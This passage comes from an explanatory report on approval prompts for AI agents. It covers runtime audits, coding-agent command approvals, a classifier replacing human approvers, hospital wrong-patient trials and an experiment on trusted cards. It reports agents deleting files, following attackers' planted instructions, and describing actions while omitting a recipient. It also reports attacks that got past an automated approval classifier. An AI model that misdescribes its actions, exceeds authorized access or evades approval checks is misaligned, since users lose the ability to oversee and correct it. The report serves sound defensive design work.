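| Fail (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls |

The researchers rated CrewAI's failure low in severity. One of the four rows without a measurement was for smolagents, which has no built-in approval.

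MCP's library passed because the arguments stay on the server while the user answers. It therefore ran the payment of 10,000 exactly as proposed, even though the request had not shown the amount.

The audit also found that every runtime that provides structured arguments, meaning named values instead of free text, leaves it to developers to turn them into a prompt. Developers who want a trusted display therefore have to build it from those values. Only OpenClaw supplied a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. These judgments come from reading code and documentation, and the audit left them out of its counts, but they are plausible because they agree with AWS's account of its own product.

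The researchers were able to test seven runtimes for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make in one run, and none had one. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 pending requests. Even a prompt that states every material detail will be of little use if it arrives with 19 others.

The failures in this audit support the case for the researchers' own approval system, so independent confirmation would be valuable, and their published code and data make it possible. The results concern the approval features that developers start with, not finished products. A careful developer can display the arguments clearly and close several of the gaps.

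### What a yes covers

When a standard calls for confirmation but lists no facts, each product decides what the user is agreeing to. Three assistants connected to the same file store could present the treasurer's call like this:

| Prompt | What the treasurer could notice |
|---|---|
| "Allow share_folder?" | The assistant wants to share something |
| "Share f_8812 with dana@example.org?" | A wrong address |
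| "Let dana@example.org view, edit and delete everything in 'Club 2026', including 31 medical forms?" | A wrong address, the wrong folder, the medical forms, or too much access |

The first prompt follows MCP's recommendations only if the inputs appear elsewhere in the dialog, but these are not requirements, so an assistant might use the prompt without showing the inputs. The treasurer can press the same "Allow" button on all three prompts, and the log will record an approval each time. Only the third prompt could obtain the treasurer's consent to giving Dana the medical forms. By approving the first, the treasurer consents to the use of a tool, which is closer to agreeing to install the file store than to agreeing to share a particular folder.

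A general protocol such as MCP arguably cannot specify which details matter for every tool. The specification's examples include a weather lookup, a database query and a shopping basket. An amount and a payee are essential for a payment but irrelevant to a weather forecast. EU legislators could settle on those two details because they were regulating one kind of action. Even for a single tool, what matters depends on the user, and a club that stores no medical forms might find the second prompt sufficient. According to the maintainers, some developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to do without them, running the agent where it can do little harm.

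This reply is right about a universal list of fields, but MCP could still require a minimum. Every tool call has a receiving server, a tool name and a set of arguments, which may be empty, and the server's schema may also declare default values. MCP could let clients run calls without asking for approval but require any client that does ask to show these facts, taken from the call and not from the model. It already takes this approach to elicitation. Clients don't have to support that feature, but those that do MUST show which server is requesting information.

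A prompt that met this minimum would show Dana's right to delete files, if the file store declares its default, but not the medical forms. Such details have to come from someone who knows the tool, most obviously the file store's developers. MCP already lets developers add their own information to a tool in a field called "_meta", which the maintainers suggest as a way to try out ideas before proposing them for the standard. They could use it to list what a prompt should show, such as the folder's name, its contents and the access granted. An assistant made by the same company could follow the list immediately, but other assistants would ignore the unfamiliar field until the standard defined it.

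The list would be only as trustworthy as the server that supplied it. The same is true of Ethereum's descriptors, which is why independent reviewers can vouch for them. Without independent review, a client could safely use the list to add information to the prompt, labelled as the server's claims, but should never use it to hide an argument.

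## Command approvals in coding agents

Coding agents can edit files and also use the shell, the text interface through which a computer runs programs. A file store's developers could list what its approval prompts should show, but nobody can be as precise about the shell, because a shell call can contain almost any command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both show the user the command when they ask for approval, but even an exact copy of the tool call can leave the user unsure what it will do.

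### An exact command with an unknown effect

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project and asks an agent to get it running. The agent proposes "python3 setup.py". This command runs the code in that file, so approving the command means approving whatever the file contains. The script might just install the project, or it might also steal the developer's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers.

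The effect e depends on the command c and on the state of the machine s, which includes the contents of every file the command uses:

e = E(c, s)

The prompt shows only the command, so the developer sees the same "python3 setup.py" whether the script is harmless or malicious. Decoding, the remedy for blind signing on Ethereum, doesn't help here because the command is already readable.

The developer could read setup.py first, which works if the script is short and self-contained. But scripts often run other people's code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", a routine command for building software. If the project relies on a malicious package, the build can read the SSH key and change the shell's settings while the prompt shows only "cargo build".

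Different commands can also have the same effect. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from deleting them through Python.

### What a diff and a file list add

A diff shows the lines that a change adds to or removes from a file. Suppose setup.py changes one line of config.json, deletes notes.md and reads the SSH key. The developer could learn the following from each kind of prompt:

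| The prompt shows | What the developer learns | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent wants to run setup.py | All three effects |
| A diff | The old and new line in config.json, and the text lost with notes.md | The script reads the key |
| A list of changed files | config.json changes and notes.md disappears | The new line, and that the script reads the key |
| A list of all files accessed | The same, plus the key | The new line, and where the key goes |

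A list of changed files lets the developer quickly spot any that the task shouldn't touch, but judging whether the changes are right requires the diff. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. Both habits were self-reported, and the correlation may only mean that careful developers check diffs and risky requests alike.

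Naming the files would help people who already check them before approving. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% said they check the command or title.

When an agent uses its built-in editing tool, the runtime can show a diff in advance, because the tool call contains the new text. A shell command has no diff until it runs. To show the command's actual effects before they become permanent, the software has to run it in an environment that holds the changes back.

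### A study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues (public problem reports on software projects), and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

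They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and impacts. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action, ignored instructions or followed an attacker's | 168 |
| The runtime's protections failed or did not suit the task | 218 |
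| The user's review failed | 105 |
| – Automatic approval | 80 |
| – Uninformative prompt | 31 |

The counts for the three main causes add up to 491, more than 290, because the causes overlap. The counts for the two kinds of review failure add up to 111, so six of the 105 reports must involve both.

One of the 31 reports is about "python3 setup.py", a command that doesn't show what the script does. Long commands can be just as uninformative. In an example from the study, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The script changed only that one word, but the user had to work this out from the code.

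These reports are direct evidence that uninformative prompts contribute to harm or expose users to it. The 80 cases of automatic approval are harder to interpret because no prompt appeared, so a better one could not have helped at that moment. Zhong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people switch approvals off because prompts are excessive and uninformative, but the counts can't separate these two causes. Public reports also can't show how often prompts fail, since hardly anyone reports a prompt that worked.

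In 68% of the study's cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Because agents often don't notice a deletion even after it happens, an approval prompt shouldn't rely on the agent to warn the user about one.

### Asking about files instead of commands

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the prompt from the command to the file. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files, with three main mechanisms:

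- **Staging** keeps the agent's changes in a holding area. The user reviews them later and decides whether to apply them to the real files.
- **Snapshots** record the state after each command. The agent receives a list of the files that the command changed, and can go back to an earlier state.
- **Progressive permission** asks the user when a program tries to access a file that no rule covers. The request states the path, the operation and the program's name.

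With YoloFS, setup.py could start without a prompt. When it tried to read the SSH key, the system would block the read and show the prompt "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" The deletion of notes.md would stay in the holding area until the developer reviewed it. The prompt for the key has to appear before the read because nobody can undo reading a secret.

This prompt is a trusted display of an effect, but it doesn't show where the key's contents would go. The design also covers only files, so it cannot hold back an email or a payment.

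The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often. Codex also needed 0.4. An automated driver answered the prompts in these tests, so it is unknown whether people would refuse the right requests or spot the damage in a final review.

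### Approval fatigue

A more detailed prompt can't help users who have stopped reading prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if that many commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some requests. But they may reject a plan because they want different software, not because they see a danger.

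Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

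This result weakens the case for fuller prompts, because the dangerous command was already on the screen. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved even early on. Some may not have understood the command, in which case a plain statement of its effect might have helped, but Anthropic did not test one. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature it wanted to make the default.

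Surveys of working developers support this. Wu and colleagues found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do this than the others (70% against 43%), so telling people about the risks may not make them more careful.

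### Claude Code's automated review

Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. It introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier replaces the user as approver. File reads and edits inside the project generally proceed without the classifier's review. For riskier calls, as Anthropic first described the design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude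 Code returns to manual prompts.

The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. It can't examine a downloaded setup.py, because it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads, so it would have to rely on a general rule against running code from outside sources.

In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a forced update that overwrites the branch's history. An approval prompt could settle this with the question "Overwrite the history of this branch?" Anthropic still advises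 users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Fewer and fuller prompts

A coding agent can show fewer prompts and put more information in each one. If software handles routine commands, the remaining prompts can state what the command would affect. Running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, also removes many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in prompts in Claude Code.

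Anthropic's work on the classifier suggests that an approver benefits from more facts. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic mainly gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A person deciding whether to let an agent upload code would want to know the same things.

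No one has tested whether people would use these facts. Anthropic's experiment did not compare prompts with different content, and the YoloFS tests involved no people. Users might pay less attention to rare prompts if they assume that the classifier has already stopped anything dangerous. More detailed prompts also take longer to read.

Asking users to write rules in advance may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), as summarized by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote beforehand blocked fewer unauthorized actions than individual prompts or automated review did. Participants set most of their rules to "ask" and explicitly approved most of the unauthorized actions when they came up.

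### What "always allow" must state

A standing approval for a command needs to state which commands it covers, in which folder, and for how long. The sample prompt in the documentation for Claude Code asks about "npm test", which runs a project's tests. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic explains elsewhere in the documentation what this option does:

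| Fact | What the user would be agreeing to | Stated in the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command pattern | "npm test" with anything after it | Yes |
| Folder | Usually the whole code repository, including its subfolders | No |
| Duration | All future sessions, until someone removes the rule | No |

Users can't tell from the words "don't ask again" how long an approval lasts. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the approval is permanent for shell commands but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits.

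Small differences in a pattern can greatly change which commands it allows. "git log *" lets an agent view a project's history, while "git *" allows every git command, including those that discard work. "devbox run *" names only one tool but also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", which attempts to delete everything in the current folder. In the Codex example, the option not to ask again covered "sed -i", so a user who wanted one word replaced could have authorized edits to any file.

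Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. This is a good rule, but it applies to the text of the commands, not their effects. "npm test" runs whatever test script the project contains, and the agent may later change that script. The approval could lapse when the script changes, but this would miss changes to other code the script uses. Limiting which files the command can access would be safer. A clearer option would read: "Run npm test with any options, anywhere in this repository, until you remove this rule, even if the test script changes."

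People may also choose a standing approval just to make the prompts stop. In a pre-study questionnaire for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" only to dismiss prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. As a similar precaution, Claude Code's auto mode ignores saved rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows any Python command. An expiry date would also limit the damage from a hasty click, and standing approvals for purchases under AP2 can already have one.

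## Patient identity in medical order confirmations

In hospitals, researchers have changed how ordering software identifies the patient and counted the mistakes clinicians then made during ordinary work. Coding agents have not yet been tested this way. The patient is the target of a medical order, so the results are evidence on whether showing the target prevents mistakes and whether showing it is enough.

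### How hospitals count wrong-patient orders

Clinicians order drugs, tests and scans by opening a patient's electronic record and filling in an order screen. A wrong-patient order is one entered in the wrong patient's record. Suppose a doctor wants to give potassium to Helen Marsh. A nurse interrupts with a question about Peter Hall, and the doctor opens his record to answer it. The doctor then orders the potassium with Hall's record still open. Hall has kidney failure, so a dose that is right for Marsh could kill him. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, which explains changes to US safety guidance, cites 2013 research that attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions.

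Staff seldom report orders placed for the wrong patient. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for these errors automatically with a retract-and-reorder measure, which counts each time a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. They checked 223 such events and confirmed 170 (76.2%) as wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which summarizes Adelman's research, reports a rate of 58 such errors per 100,000 orders and says one clinician in six made at least one during the year.

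The measure counts only near misses, which the clinician notices and corrects. If the doctor never realizes that the potassium went to Hall, the measure doesn't count the error.

### A trial of showing and re-entering identity

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues compared three versions of the ordering software in a randomized trial. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

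| Group | What happened before the clinician could order | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event relative to no prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing | 1 |
| Identity shown | The software showed the patient's name, sex and age, and the clinician clicked once to confirm | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Identity re-entered | The clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |

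Because these events are rare, the odds ratios are close to ratios of rates. For every 100 near misses clinicians would make without a prompt, they would make about 84 if they saw the patient's identity and about 60 if they typed it. The intervals for the two prompts do not overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effects on real errors may have been larger. About 24% of the events the researchers checked were not wrong-patient orders, and an identity prompt would presumably not affect those. If the same share applied during the trial, the observed ratio is 0.24 + 0.76r, where r is the ratio for real errors. Solving for r gives about 0.79 for showing the identity and 0.47 for re-entry, so re-entry may have prevented about half of the real near misses.

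The count could also fall without clinicians making fewer mistakes. A clinician who has just confirmed the patient's identity may feel less need to check again after placing the order, and so cancel fewer wrong orders. The trial can't rule this out, although it seems unlikely to explain a 40% drop.

### Why typing may have worked better

Both prompts concerned the same fact, so the extra benefit of re-entry did not come from giving clinicians more information. The prompt that only displayed the identity may even have contained more, since the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Investigating Wrong Patient Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Errors*, also lists the room number and medical record number for that prompt.

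Typing could help in several ways. The doctor might type "HM, female, 71" from memory, and the software could detect that the open record belongs to someone else. She might instead copy the details from Hall's record and notice the mistake as she reads them. Or the few seconds of delay might give her time to remember what she was doing. Adelman and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but they have different implications for design. If the comparison matters most, a prompt should not display the answer beside the text box. If the delay matters most, a short wait before the button becomes active might work nearly as well as typing.

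A hospital in the Bronx later asked emergency clinicians to type the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks. The study compared one department before and after the change, so other causes could have contributed, but the drop was similar in size to the trial's.

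*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds per ordering session in the version tested in the 2013 trial. The Bronx version initially added 6.2 seconds, but 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system better. At 6.6 seconds per session, re-entry would add almost seven minutes to a shift with 60 sessions.

In the trial, requiring one click did not prevent most of the near misses. A content specification for approval prompts can require the prompt to state the target, but someone must also decide whether the approver has to do anything with that information before approving.

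### Photographs and names that differ

Some later studies reduced errors without asking clinicians to do anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration and displaying the photograph in a banner on the patient's record. Across 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, there were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without one.

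That gap corresponds to 28% lower odds, or 43% lower (95% interval 39–48%) after adjusting for differences in patients and other circumstances. The researchers did not assign photographs at random. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, but clinicians were also less likely to place orders for the wrong patient when treating them.

Salmasian and colleagues considered the effect larger than those of earlier interventions, but the comparison depends on the unit of analysis. When they counted ordering sessions, as in the 2013 trial, the reduction was 35%, slightly smaller than the 40% for re-entry. The two studies took place in different hospitals and years, so the evidence does not clearly show that either method is better.

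The trend over time is another reason for caution. After the photography campaign began, the share of orders with a photograph grew by about two percentage points a month. If photographs caused the whole gap between 186 and 133, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 events per 100,000 orders each month, but the reported fall was only 0.19. Photographs may have helped less than the direct comparison implies, or something else may have been pushing errors up. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system, again without random assignment.

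A newer randomized trial, also led by Adelman, provides stronger evidence. Its registration, as reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2018), lists 10,426 participants and a study period of November 2021 to April 2024. In hospitals using Epic software, the researchers assigned clinicians to see a photograph in the banner, in a pop-up they had to click, in both, or not at all.

All three ways of showing the photograph significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary from the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ). The banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. Adelman favours the banner because the small gain from adding a pop-up was probably not worth the extra alert fatigue. AHRQ gives no effect sizes, and there could still be a modest difference between the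 banner and the pop-up.

This finding doesn't contradict the earlier trial, because neither photograph display required clinicians to type anything. It suggests that a click adds little when the fact is easy to take in. A clinician who has met Marsh can see at a glance that the face on the screen is not hers. Reading "Peter Hall, 58" takes slightly more attention, which an interrupted doctor may not have.

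A photograph in the banner takes almost none of clinicians' time, while re-entry takes a considerable amount. In the Boston department, clinicians made 474 near misses per 100,000 sessions when there was no photograph. If re-entry prevented 40% of these at 6.6 seconds a session, clinicians would spend about 183 hours typing per 100,000 sessions to prevent about 190 near misses, or roughly an hour for each. The photo equipment cost the hospital less than $1,600. But a photograph can help only if it is on the screen, and even in the last four months of the Boston study, clinicians placed just 46% of orders with one displayed.

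A displayed name can itself cause confusion. Hospitals often gave newborns similar temporary names, such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". In a 50-bed intensive care unit, Adelman and colleagues replaced these with names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a near miss fell by 36%. This was another before-and-after study, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A prompt that states the target helps only if its wording distinguishes that target from others the user might confuse it with. For example, "Send to Dana?" is inadequate if the user's address book contains two Danas.

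US guidance once recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, to make mix-ups less likely in the first place. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested this restriction with 3,356 clinicians and about 4.5 million ordering sessions and found that it did not reduce wrong-patient orders. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* adds that some clinicians got round such limits by borrowing a colleague's login. The updated guidance drops the recommendation.

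### When software drafts the order

The clinicians in these studies wrote their own orders. The doctor already knew she wanted to treat Marsh, so the prompt only had to show her that Hall's record was open. Someone approving an agent's proposal may have no target in mind to compare it with.

Suppose an AI system reads the overnight blood results and mistakenly drafts a potassium order for Hall. If the doctor first learns of the order from the approval prompt, his name and photograph won't expose the mistake, because she had no patient in mind for it. Identity is still a material detail, but she also needs to know why the order is for him, so the prompt should show his latest potassium level and his kidney disease, taken from his record and not from the agent's explanation.

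Re-entry could lose much of its value for the same reason. The doctor would copy "PH, male, 58" from the draft, and the software would report a match. Typing should help more when the approver has a patient in mind before seeing the draft. If the doctor had asked the agent to order potassium for Marsh, she could enter the patient's details before seeing the draft, and fixed code could compare them with the record that the order would affect. If her request already identified Marsh clearly, the code could use the request for that comparison, and she wouldn't need to type anything. None of these trials tested such an arrangement.

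Hospital mix-ups are also accidents, but someone who plants instructions for an agent can choose a target that looks right, as with the stranger who registers as "Harbour Shoes". A prompt that catches accidental mix-ups may be much less effective against deliberate imitation, especially if the approver checks only initials or a first name.

An order for the right patient can still be unsafe. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) analyzed a year of orders at a large US health system. Clinicians cancelled 259,171 medication orders within 30 minutes of placing them, then reordered 20,153 of these with a different dose and 5,764 for a different patient. Some clinicians probably just changed their minds about the dose, but a prompt that showed only the patient's identity would not reveal any dose errors.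 An approval prompt for a drafted prescription would have to show at least the patient, drug, dose, route and frequency.

AI drafting could also make such errors harder to count. The search that Spector and colleagues describe excludes computer-generated orders. It is unclear whether an order that software drafts and a doctor signs counts as computer-generated, so a hospital would have to decide before comparing error rates. The count also depends on clinicians noticing their mistakes within minutes, and a doctor who only approved an order may be slower to notice than one who wrote it.

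## An experiment comparing the agent's description with the recorded action

The hospital trials changed how ordering software identified the patient, but every version took the identity from the patient's record. An agent's approval prompt may instead repeat the agent's description of its action, which can omit or misstate part of what the agent will do. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues measured how much this matters by showing approvers either the agent's description or a trusted display, which they call a trusted card, and counting how many harmful requests the approvers refused.

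The approvers were 15 language models and several simple programs that imitate different ways of reading a prompt. No people took part, so the results apply most directly to products in which a model answers the prompts, such as Claude Code's auto mode.

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks an agent to email the club's budget figures to Dana, the accountant. The agent's tool call also copies in an address the treasurer has never seen. The agent describes the action as "Emailing the budget figures to Dana", which is true but incomplete.

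### The effect descriptor

The trusted card is built from an effect descriptor, a structured record of the tool call. A program called the gateway, which runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control, creates the descriptor and later carries out the action. For the treasurer's email, it would contain:

| Field | What it records | The treasurer's email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The tool's name | send_email |
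| Class of effect | Read, write, delete, send, pay, run a program, use the network or administer a system | Send |
| Typed arguments | Every argument, with its declared type | Two recipients, a subject and a body of text |
| Targets | Every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call | Dana's address and the unknown one |
| Requester | The user, the session and the agent, and where the agent claims the request came from | The treasurer, this session, this agent, and "the user's message" |
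| Times | When the gateway issued the request and when it expires | 10:00 and 10:10 |

The class of effect lets one rule cover many tools. A mail program's tools and a chat service's tools have different names, but a rule to ask before sending anything to a new recipient can apply to both.

The gateway uses types to determine what each value means. It accepts at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so the card shows at most one figure. Developers list the arguments each tool may take, and the gateway rejects any call that contains others. If a tool has no such list, the gateway always requires approval and notes the missing list on the card.

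The gateway collects targets from all the arguments, so it treats the unknown address the same way as Dana's. Most of the requester field identifies who is acting, but the origin of the request is only the agent's claim, and the card labels it unverified. The expiry time prevents a forgotten request from running days later.

The gateway also standardizes values, for example by writing email addresses in lower case and file paths in full. The descriptor never includes the agent's explanation.

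The name "effect descriptor" slightly overstates what it contains. It records the call and the class of effect, but not the call's specific consequences. The call and its consequences are nearly the same for an email, but not for a command that runs a script.

### Binding the approval to the descriptor

When a call needs approval, the process has four steps:

1. The gateway stores the descriptor Δ and computes its hash, h = H(Δ). It gives the agent only a reference number for the request.
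2. The treasurer opens the gateway's page on a phone and sees a card built from Δ.
3. If the treasurer approves, the phone uses a passkey, a secret key for signing, to sign c = H(h, id, n, g). Here id is the reference number, n is a random number used once, and g is the hash of any standing approval that the treasurer gives at the same time.
4. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once.

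If the agent returns with different arguments, their hash does not match h and the gateway runs nothing. Dynamic linking applies this check to an amount and a payee, and the descriptor extends it to every argument. Because the signature also covers g, the agent cannot widen a standing approval later. A standing approval may leave open an amount up to a cap and text up to a set length, but never a recipient, account, web address or file path.

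Kodathala and colleagues simulated several ways of changing or reusing an action after approval. All the attempts succeeded when the approval covered only a session and failed against the gateway.

They also proved the binding with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. The proof that an executed action is one the user approved rests on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the recorded facts on the card, not from the agent's explanation.
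- Nobody else can register a phone in the user's name.
- The page shows the card for the same request that the phone signs.

The last assumption is necessary because the phone signs c without displaying what c stands for. Signed mandates have the same limitation. The assumption about how the user decides concerns behaviour, so no proof can establish it.

### Six rules for the card

A complete descriptor can still produce a misleading card, so the design has six rules for turning one into the other:

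1. **The card marks each value's type and puts text in quotation marks.** Otherwise two different calls could look the same, because a yes/no setting of true would look like the word "true".
2. **Unusual characters appear as visible codes, and the card shortens long values.** A run of blank characters becomes a count, and a shortened value comes with a warning and a button to expand it. This stops part of an argument from being invisible or off the screen.
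3. **Argument names appear in their own section with a fixed prefix.** The agent may have chosen these names, so the approver should not mistake them for the card's own labels.
4. **The title lists every target.** An approver who saw only the expected recipient might not look for others. The gateway also checks whether each recipient is new.
5. **The card flags any command that contains program code to be run directly.** The name of the program that runs the code reveals little about what the code will do.
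6. **The agent's explanation is collapsed at first and labelled as untrusted.** It may be false, and the approver should see the recorded facts before reading it.

The rules are meant to ensure that different action descriptors never produce the same card, and an automated test in the researchers' code checks this. Different actions can produce the prompt "Pay the invoice?", so it lacks this property.

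However, two cards can satisfy the formula and still be easy to confuse, for example when their account numbers differ by one digit. The sample cards also print the tool's internal name, labels such as "arg.to" and a shortened hash. A language model has no trouble with these, but the treasurer might wonder which of them matter. The design handles what a card contains better than how the card displays it, and a long title would bring back the problem of payment batches with too many payees to read.

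### Fifteen models, 34 requests

For the main experiment, Kodathala and colleagues wrote 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The harmless ones closely resembled harmful requests, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. A program selected the newest text model from each of nine vendors, plus a cheaper one if the vendor had one.

Each model received the user's request exactly as typed, along with one of three prompts: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, or the trusted card alone. The model's instructions were to approve only what the user had asked for and to give a short reason. Each model judged every version four times, for a total of 15 × 34 × 3 × 4 = 6,120 decisions.

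| Share of requests refused | Agent's description | Trusted card with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all models | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Harmful, lowest and highest model | 0.13 and 0.52 | 0.90 and 1.00 |
| Harmless, all models | 0 | 0.16 |
| Harmless, lowest and highest model | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.39 |

Every model refused a larger number of harmful requests when shown the card than when shown the description. In one request, which resembled the treasurer's email, the description left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved this request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. One model explained its approval by saying "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was a reasonable conclusion from the description.

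Much of the gap comes from how the researchers wrote the descriptions. The harmful requests fell into eight groups, and in three the description contained no trace of the harm. The models refused none of those requests when shown the description and all of them when shown the card. Some harmful and harmless requests had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the description alone. In another group, the description happened to repeat a suspicious web address, and the models refused 96% of those requests without seeing the card.

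The 0.30 therefore depends on the mix of requests and does not estimate how often real agents misdescribe their actions. The 0.98 is more informative because it shows that current models generally use the relevant facts when a prompt contains them. They did worst, at 0.88, in a group where the wrong value was visible but looked plausible.

People might do much worse with the same card. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. That experiment didn't test descriptors or the six rules, but it is a good reason not to assume that human approvers would reach 0.98.

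### Harmless requests that the models refused

The rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 0 to 0.16, comes mostly from a flaw in the test material. The researchers filled messages and uploads with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and this text appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. When asked to approve sending a report, for example, many models refused because the card showed that the "report" was only a placeholder.

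The models cited the placeholder in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless cards would be about 0.02. The other 15 refusals all concerned one payment whose memo mentioned a credit that the user had not mentioned. The placeholders cannot explain the models' success on harmful requests, because the models cited them in only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of harmful cards. Counting all 81 as misses would still leave a refusal rate of 0.92.

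A false refusal rate matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Using the agent's description, the models would let seven harmful requests through and refuse no harmless ones. With the card, they would usually let no harmful requests through, but they would refuse about 158 harmless ones at a false refusal rate of 0.16, or about 20 at a rate of 0.02.

Even 20 is probably too high for ordinary work, because the researchers chose harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own staff, a rate that would give about four in this example. The comparison is rough because that classifier works differently and reads different information.

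It was also reasonable for the models to flag the placeholders. If an agent were about to send Dana an email with "budget goes here" in place of the figures, the treasurer would want to know. A fuller card shows ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, but it also gives the approver more details to misunderstand.

### Showing the agent's explanation beside the card

Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any language model, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

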